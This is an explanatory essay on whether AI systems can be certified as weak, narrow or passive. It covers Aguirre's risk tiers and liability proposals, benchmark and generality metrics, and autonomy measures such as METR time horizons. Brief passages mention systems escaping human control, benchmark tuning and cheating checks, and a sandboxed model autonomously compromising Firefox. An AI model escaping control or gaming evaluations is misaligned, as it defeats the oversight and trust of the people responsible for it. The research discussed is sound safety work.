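# Measuring and guaranteeing the absence of one dangerous property in capable AI systems

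## The proposal to leave out one of three properties

Some researchers propose to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer by building systems that lack high capability, high generality or high autonomy. Capability, which some writers call intelligence, is how well a system performs at its best tasks compared with human experts. A system without high capability is called weak. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or readily learn, and a system without high generality is called narrow. Autonomy is how far a system can carry out many-step tasks and act in the world without human involvement, and a system without high autonomy is called passive. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued that the most acute dangers arise where all three properties are high. If so, a developer could avoid those dangers by leaving one property out, and still offer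 a very useful system.

Some familiar machines already lack at least one of the three properties. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, consider two of them easy to control: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does nothing else, and the robotic lawn mower, which works unsupervised but is neither highly capable nor general. A future self-driving car that drives better than any human would be both autonomous and capable, but they still rate the risk of losing control of it as negligible because it could only drive. These machines are narrow because nobody tried to make them general. Large general-purpose models are a harder case because, by the same account, they have been gaining in all three properties at once.

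### Models, systems and safety cases

Nearly all modern AI uses neural networks, mathematical structures with billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine the output for a given input. Developers set these weights through training, not by hand. The training procedure measures how well the network does at a task, shifts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody can determine all of a network's abilities by inspecting the finished weights. Aguirre notes that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, gained skills its trainers had neither predicted nor intended as it learned to generate text.

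Training happens in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is later, smaller-scale training that changes a finished model, for instance by training it on a large collection of radiological images. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and alter these open-weight models.

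A model is a trained network. People use it as part of a system, which also includes the software, tools and permissions around the model. In the same report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and a plan to follow. This lets a network that only produces text work through a long task.

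The distinction between model and system can affect who is held legally responsible. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents without finding a consistent definition of either term. They describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application for producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of their system had brought out the behaviour. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, so anyone who declares a property absent has to specify whether they mean the model or the system.

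A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries publish such cases, with figures like the mean time between failures.

### Aguirre's triple intersection

Aguirre has ties to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. He considers "human-level AI", the usual definition of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), nearly useless, because people differ too much for there to be one human level, and AI already far exceeds people at some tasks while trailing them at others. He proposes that AGI stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence corresponds to capability. In his view, only humans combined all three to a high degree as of early 2025. The proposal for "Scientist AI", a system that pursues no goals,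 uses a different three-part analysis, of agency itself.

The combination matters to him because software with all three properties could replace people entirely, while software lacking one still needs a person to supply it. He expects the combination to lead to mass disruption of work and institutions, destructive technology in many more hands, war between states that fear falling behind, and systems that escape human control.

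He also wants hard caps on the computation that goes into AI, but he calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless a cap were quite low, it would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. So he adds rules that depend on the properties themselves, which require him to define what counts as "strong" for each one.

| Property | A system is strong if it | Examples | Non-examples |
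|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | self-driving vehicles, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and has significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
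| Intelligence (capability) | matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

MuZero is a game-learning program from Google DeepMind, and o3 is a model that OpenAI trained for extended reasoning. The regulatory tiers depend on how many of the three properties are strong. RT stands for risk tier, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

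| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | strong in two | registration with a national authority | an approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | a safety case that guarantees the bound, plus a non-removable kill switch, controllability, alignment with human values, cybersecurity and robustness to malicious use |
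| RT-4 | more than 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | prohibited likewise |

Regulation of this kind takes years, so Aguirre proposes liability law as a faster instrument. Developers of systems in the triple intersection would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm even if no one proves fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so every party in the chain from model to product would be answerable, and the parties would have to settle their shares among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The proposal includes several safe harbours, each of which returns the developer to ordinary, fault-based liability. A system qualifies if it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow, if a risk analysis or proof shows it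 to be safe and controllable, or if it is weak, narrow or passive. For every harbour except the one for low computation, the developer would have to prepare a safety case and have an agency or an accredited auditor approve it.

### Three meanings of "absent"

Of the definitions of these three harbours, only the one for passive systems mentions modification. Weak means roughly below human expert level at the tasks for which the AI "is intended". Narrow means specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks. Passive means that the system can hardly act, or complete a complicated, multi-step task, unless a person is directly involved and in control, and that this stays true "even under modest modification". A chatbot does not meet this last definition merely by having no tools, because the developer must also show that it would stay passive after modest modification.

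The definition of weak has no comparable safeguard, and it has another gap. Aguirre judges strong intelligence by the tasks a model does best but weakness by the tasks it is meant for. A model meant for tutoring that was mediocre at it but excellent at hacking would therefore count as strong in the tiers and weak in the safe harbour.

GPT-4 is a harder case. Aguirre lists it as not strongly autonomous, although his definition covers systems that people can easily make autonomous, and he says elsewhere that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". He also puts the chance that human-level agency will come from combining existing models with known techniques at 90 per cent. The likeliest way to reconcile these statements is that GPT-4 counted as passive because it was too unreliable to get far in a scaffold. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p* and nobody catches the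 errors, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Aguirre notes that a 20-step task needs about 97 per cent reliability per step to succeed half the time. At 99.9 per cent, the same scaffold would get through nearly 700 steps with the same odds. On this reading, a better model in the same scaffold would not be passive.

Behind these difficulties lie three different claims that are easy to run together.

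Saying that a system lacks a property can mean that the property is low in the system as deployed. With its present scaffold and permissions, the system does not act on its own, or does not perform at expert level. Testers can check that configuration directly, but their result no longer applies once somebody changes it.

Another claim is that the property is hard to raise. Such a claim must specify the opponent and how much further training, money and skill they would need to bring the property up to a given level. Aguirre's definition of "passive" is a claim of this kind, but it gives no number, and "modest" could mean an afternoon of programming or a month of fine-tuning. He leaves such terms to standards that companies, non-governmental organisations and public agencies would write together.

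The strongest claim is that nobody can raise a system's level of the property. Taken literally, this is false for an open-weight model, because a person with enough computing power can keep training it until nothing of the original remains. It can be true if an outside mechanism keeps the system's weights and software fixed, but then the guarantee is only as good as the mechanism. Aguirre's non-removable kill switch and his account of a guarantee as an event's probability plus a reason to believe that probability both relate to this claim.

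Which claim a developer needs to make depends on who will have the system. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove every removable guardrail from a widely available model, and that closed models will spread too unless their security is very good. Under those assumptions, evidence that a property is low in the system as deployed has little value.

Research agendas have moved between these claims without much comment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covered systems without autonomy by discussing training methods that would make the model itself less of an agent. The 2026 edition instead lists sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can reach but leaves the model unchanged. Under limited generality, the 2026 edition lists "machine unlearning", which suppresses knowledge of a hazardous field such as biological weapons. But a language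 model that has lost one field is still strongly general by Aguirre's definition. It is not practical to narrow a model whose value lies in its breadth, though removing a dangerous field from it may be.

### Harm from one or two properties

All this would be worth the effort only if leaving out one property removed most of the danger. Aguirre qualifies that premise in a note, where he says that an expert virology AI, even a narrow and passive one, should probably go in a higher tier than its properties imply. Counting properties alone would put it in RT-1, which has no requirements before training, while MuZero, which plays games, would be in RT-2 and need registration. The count ignores what a system is good at, and the virology system is dangerous because of its expertise.

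The virology system is dangerous because a person can supply what it lacks. Aguirre describes the general form of this risk in the chapter *Engineering the future*. Someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to commit a serious crime. A capable and obedient tool would make that unnecessary. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may suffice where responsible parties manage access, and he wants strong restrictions on public release. These measures don't depend on the tool being passive.

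Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar view about extreme outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They accept that combinations of properties matter when an autonomous system is the source of the harm, but call such properties "neither a universal checklist nor sufficient conditions for catastrophe". People can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and those systems may at first work exactly as their makers intended. Their conditions for the autonomous case also include access to outside systems and persistence over time, neither of which is among Aguirre's three.

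Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object from another direction. For them risk rises with autonomy alone. They grade systems by how much of the program's course the model controls:

- A simple processor only produces output.
- A router chooses between paths that a programmer has laid down.
- A tool-calling system picks a function and its inputs.
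- A multi-step agent decides which steps to take and when to stop.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

They then assessed how each level of this scale affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks, such as false output, come from the base model and are present at every level. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with each level. They see a sharp change in security at the top level, where an agent writes its own code and can create breaches nobody foresaw. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block its contact with third parties. Because autonomy may also improve assistance and efficiency, they favour semi-autonomous systems over none.

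This argument rests on product descriptions, literature and examples, without measured rates of harm, and it does not show that autonomy matters more than the other two properties. It does, however, include a telling example from 1980, when warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. It took people cross-checking other warning systems to expose the error. The computers had neither generality nor anything like expert judgement, but if they had had the authority to respond, autonomy alone would have been enough to cause a disaster.

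The two scales also measure different things. Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures who controls the program, so a weak model that runs its own code is fully autonomous. Aguirre's measures what the system can accomplish, so the same model would not be strongly autonomous until it could finish something substantial. An inspector can determine who controls the program by reading the scaffold, but has to test what the system can accomplish, and the answer changes whenever someone swaps in a better model.

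The premise is strongest for loss of control, where a system has to act, cope with the unexpected and outperform the people trying to stop it. It is much weaker for misuse and accidents. Aguirre himself says that a tool may be unsafe, like a chainsaw, but considers that better than a pet tiger. He expects systems that are strong in two of the three properties to need "major efforts to manage".

Aguirre also concedes that systems without one of the three properties may be hard to build. Pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, he writes, and an extremely general and capable system may be hard to keep from being "easily turned autonomous". It is also hard to keep a system narrow. Driving is nominally one task, yet a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it as reliably as safety requires. Aguirre suggests that autonomy could be limited by training "myopic" systems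 with hobbled planning ability, or question-answering "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

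## Measuring capability and generality

To show that a system is weak or narrow, a developer needs a way to measure its capability or generality. Most measures of capability use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People can take the same tests, which makes it possible to compare a model directly with human experts.

### Single tests and human experts

GPQA Diamond, a typical benchmark, has 198 biology, chemistry and physics questions that experts wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to the leaderboard site CodeSOTA, people with doctorates score about 65 per cent in their own field, and experts from other fields score 34 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9 per cent.

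Models compare less well with people at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the six met the institute's standard for an employee. Both results can be right, since answering exam questions is a small part of what a scientist or analyst does. So any claim that a system is weak has to name the tasks. Aguirre judges strong capability by what a system does best, so his definition gives more weight to the exam results.

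Single tests also stop being useful quickly, as models approach perfect scores. ARC-AGI-3 presents puzzles without instructions, so the solver has to work out what to do. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that when the test came out in March 2026, people solved all of it and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. About six months later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave that model's score as 99.9 per cent. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026 and its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then scored 98 per cent.

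A test no longer separates good models once they all score near 100 per cent. Scores near zero are just as uninformative. For example, the March scores did not show how close the next generation was. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how progress has generally outrun the evaluations researchers built to measure it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with worn-out tests by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

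expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It can do this because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty.

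WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Near that difficulty, scores therefore rise faster with ECI on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The formula predicts that a model at 174 will score about 91 per cent on WeirdML and over 99 per cent on ARC-AGI, so the index depends on a steady supply of harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model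 in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that a rival merged index also puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with GPT-6.2 Astra second.

The ECI is good for comparing general-purpose models but much less useful for showing that a system is weak. The scale has no mark for human experts, so a low score does not show that a system is less capable than they are. A single score also averages over a model's different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 170 on mathematics tests and 164 on software tests. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their domain. Aguirre's expert virology system could be such a model.

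Scores can also be too high, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. The current statistical method cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results are sensitive to that choice.

### Training compute as a legal proxy

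Lawmakers want a quantity that a developer can calculate before the model exists. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per weight for each fragment of text in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights passes 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion fragments.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives that figure legal force. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and to pose systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 is a hundred times higher.

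Better algorithms weaken both numbers, because they let developers get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall a hundredfold, from 10^27 operations to 10^25, in about four and a half years. The ECI offers another way to estimate this rate, because its capability scores are calculated without assumptions about compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports results in line with earlier work. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms improve.

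Reasoning models add a second difficulty because part of their performance comes from working through a problem at length before answering, and a count of training operations leaves out that computation. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Aguirre's separate cap on operations per second partly addresses this difficulty.

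Training compute is also a poor measure of how capable a specialized system is. AlphaFold outperforms human experts, though its training took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. A system below a compute threshold can therefore still be capable, and a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year.

### Rival measures of generality

Researchers agree far less about generality. The simplest scheme, from *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates performance on levels from 0 to 5 and separately classes systems as narrow or general. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. General systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

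| Level | Performance compared with skilled adults | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, competent | at least the 50th percentile | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
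| 5, superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Level 0 is for software without AI. The grid separates performance from breadth, as the proposal to leave out one property requires. But breadth has only two values, and Morris and colleagues did not set a list of tasks for deciding between them, so it is unclear where to place a system that does well in four fields out of ten.

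The AI Act's definition is looser still. A general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added an indicator, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. A model can meet the indicator without being general-purpose, as with a speech transcriber that can do little else, and a model trained with less compute may, exceptionally, be general-purpose. European law therefore uses training compute as a rough sign of generality at 10^23 operations and of dangerous capability at 10^25, though compute measures neither.

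*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify the breadth of an AI system's abilities. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score.

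| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The framework specifies tasks, which people assess by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it slow to apply, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. The framework also measures only the range of an educated adult's abilities, so expertise beyond that range, such as knowing how to design a pathogen, adds nothing to the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, notes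 that breadth here means coverage of domains. The score does not capture whether a system can cope with conditions unlike any it has met.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. A plain average lets a brilliant result in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the average is

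A(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, A(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which is almost zero if even one score is near zero. Fourati averages A(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent, the figure he had for it, to 24 per cent.

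All these schemes depend on how the domains are divided. If mathematics were split into five domains, a system that is good only at mathematics would look broad. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by defining a fully general system as one that solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. Such a system may be quite weak, like an assistant that can do all sorts of tasks as long as they are simple.

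They write ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Capability Ψ is the area under that curve, and M measures how far the area extends towards the difficult end:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh  and  M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

From these they calculate the spread S and the generality Γ:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/S

If a system solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it, M is Ψ²/2, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. The spread grows if the system fails easy tasks and solves hard ones.

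Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this by comparing 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, where the solver has to continue a sequence of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions performed very well, but they were less general than most of the people, because they solved difficult series of one kind and failed simple series of another. The measure showed this without anyone having to define the kinds beforehand. Its weakness is that the results depend on the difficulty scale. When the team compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general on one scale and a support vector machine was the most general on another.

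Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, drops the range of tasks altogether. A system is narrow, on this definition, if a person has to change it whenever a new context calls for new behaviour. It is less narrow the more it adapts by itself. Kriuk's index of adaptivity is

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ

where h is the number of settings a person has to choose for a new task, h_max is the number for a system that somebody tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is performance relative to that system. With 10 settings instead of 50, and 90 per cent of the performance, the index is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

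Kriuk's book reports no experiments, and its definition is awkward for safety purposes. It counts most large language models as narrow because people write the prompts and do the fine-tuning. Yet a model that a person can redirect from contract law to virology with one sentence poses the risk Aguirre fears from general systems in the wrong hands. Kriuk's measure reflects human involvement more than range, so it is closer to a measure of autonomy.

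MuZero, a program that learns to play games, shows how much these definitions differ. Aguirre calls it strongly general because it learns games without being taught them. It is not general-purpose under the Commission's indicator, because it doesn't generate language, images or video. It would score close to zero in the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Two systems with the same average

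The equal weighting of domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues can give the same score to a system with uniform ability and one that excels in a single domain. Suppose that each of ten domains has tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to difficulty 1.9 in all ten domains and none beyond, so it scores 19 per cent in each. System B solves every task in one domain, but only those up to difficulty 1 in the other nine. It scores 100 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in each of the others, which also averages 19 per cent.

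The difficulty-based measure does separate them. A's curve stays at 1 until difficulty 1.9 and then falls to 0, which gives Ψ = 1.9 and S = 0. B's curve stays at 1 until difficulty 1, then drops to 0.1 and stays there until difficulty 10. The area under B's curve is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so its Ψ is the same as A's. But M is 0.5 + 4.95 = 5.45, so S = √(10.9 − 3.61) = 2.7.

A third system, C, solves everything in nine domains and nothing in the tenth.

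| | A: even | B: one peak | C: one gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, per cent | 19 | 19 | 90 |
| Fourati's score, per cent | 19 | 13 | 38 |
| Capability Ψ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Spread S | 0 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Generality Γ | infinite | 0.37 | 0.33 |

C performs perfectly in nine fields out of ten, yet it has a lower generality than B, which is good at only one. The single gap also cuts C's score on Fourati's measure by more than half. Both measures penalise unevenness, which helps avoid declaring a lopsided system to be AGI but makes it too easy to certify a broad system as narrow. C resembles a broad model from which a developer has removed one dangerous field, and treating its low generality as a sign that it is limited would be a serious mistake.

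B's average score is low and its generality is modest, but if its one strong domain is virology, a regulator could not detect the danger from either number. The regulator would need to see the score for each domain.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A test result shows how one configuration of a system performed with one set of instructions. Fourati cites GPT-5 scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of reasoning puzzles, of about 10 per cent for the High version and about 18 per cent for the Pro version. Someone who had seen only the lower score would have underestimated what GPT-5 could do on these puzzles by nearly half.

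Let a(t, e) be the system's score on task t when the tester uses method e, where a method includes the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and any further training. The system's capability on that task is the maximum of a(t, e) over all the methods available to whoever will use it. A tester tries some of those methods and reports the best score. The true maximum is at least that high and may be much higher. Trying more methods can raise the reported score but never lower it.

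Bogaart and colleagues report that researchers at Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attack web browsers in an isolated environment. The model compromised six recent versions of Firefox without human input, for about $1,000 each. The researchers did not manage the same with Chrome, but they note that better prompting or a stronger model could change that. The experiment therefore shows that GLM 5.3 can compromise recent versions of Firefox, but leaves open whether it can compromise Chrome.

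A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's ability to answer the benchmark's questions, but not necessarily on the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, because the model may have memorised the answers. Tuning for popular tests can therefore make a system look more capable or more general than it is. This error may waste money, but it does not make a dangerous system look safe.

A tester can show that a system is general by finding many different tasks that it does well. A claim that it is narrow requires an upper bound on how well it can do each task outside the permitted range, using any method. None of the scores above provides such a bound. Testing a random sample of tasks can give a statistical bound, but only for tasks drawn in the same way and for the methods the testers used.

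Which methods count depends on the kind of absence the developer claims. If the developer claims only that the property is low in the deployed system, the methods are those available to an ordinary user, mostly different prompts. If the developer claims that the property is hard to raise, they include all the software and fine-tuning that a stated budget could buy. The definitions often don't specify which methods count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

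Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish actual generality (what a system can already do) from potential generality (what it could learn to do). Their formulas apply to both, but they measured only actual generality in their experiments. Aguirre's definition of a strongly general system includes a significant ability to learn new tasks, so a system that has performed poorly so far could still meet that part of the definition.

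The case for calling AlphaFold narrow rests on its inputs and outputs, not on low scores in law or history. It takes descriptions of molecules and returns their shapes, so no prompt could make it write a legal brief in its present form. A language model can accept and produce any text, so its inputs and outputs set no comparable limit.

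## Measuring autonomy

A language model can write commands for a computer, so a developer who wants to call it passive has to measure its autonomy. Researchers use "autonomy level" for three different things: the role a design gives the user, the length of task a model could finish alone, and the freedom users actually allow it. The same product can score low on one and high on another.

The word "agent" also lacks a shared definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

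### The role a design gives the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | helps on request | plans the work and makes the decisions |
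| 2 | collaborator | plans and works alongside the user | edits the plan, shares out tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3 | consultant | leads the planning and the work | gives feedback and preferences, may be unable to take over |
| 4 | approver | works alone unless it is stuck or needs permission | removes obstacles, approves or refuses |
| 5 | observer | works alone throughout | watches and can switch it off |

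Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. In their example, a user asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The request and the agent's model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1, the user looks for reports and opens the data, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user might give it the reading and do the data analysis. At level 3, the agent carries out most of the plan and asks the user questions, such as which literature to explore further.

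They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends partly on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

A low level on this definition doesn't guarantee that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the request as the user, and that can be another AI system. A level 1 agent with an AI operator could run with nobody watching. They propose that outside bodies issue certificates of an agent's level, but a regulator would learn little about human control from a certificate unless it also specified who the user is.

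An inspector can read much of a design from the scaffold's code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers looked at ten applications, without running them, and rated each as lower, middle or higher autonomy on five attributes. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

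| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | conversation only | can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | limits on internet, memory and computation | access to the internet and the host machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | fixed sequence of steps | no set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | always consults the user | never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
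| Observability | dashboards or explanations for users | no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which is respectable for a first attempt. It was lowest for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which do not appear in the framework's code. This weakness matters because a regulator would particularly want to know what a system can do to the outside world. The raters also had trouble comparing different kinds of human involvement. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools.

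Inspection takes little effort and does not require running a dangerous agent. But it does not assess the model, and the design it examines may be very easy to change. In AutoGen, a single setting determines whether an agent always consults a person, does so only about when to stop, or never does. Someone with the code can move an application from the lowest rating for human involvement to the highest by changing one word. Even an agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply.

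### What a model could finish alone

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours.

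The measurements up to May 2026 use a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

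The testers then combine the model with a scaffold, adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and run the agent six times on each task in the main set. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so its α is about twice its β.

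The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate q:

h(q) = h(0.5) × ((1 − q) / q)^(ln 2 / β)

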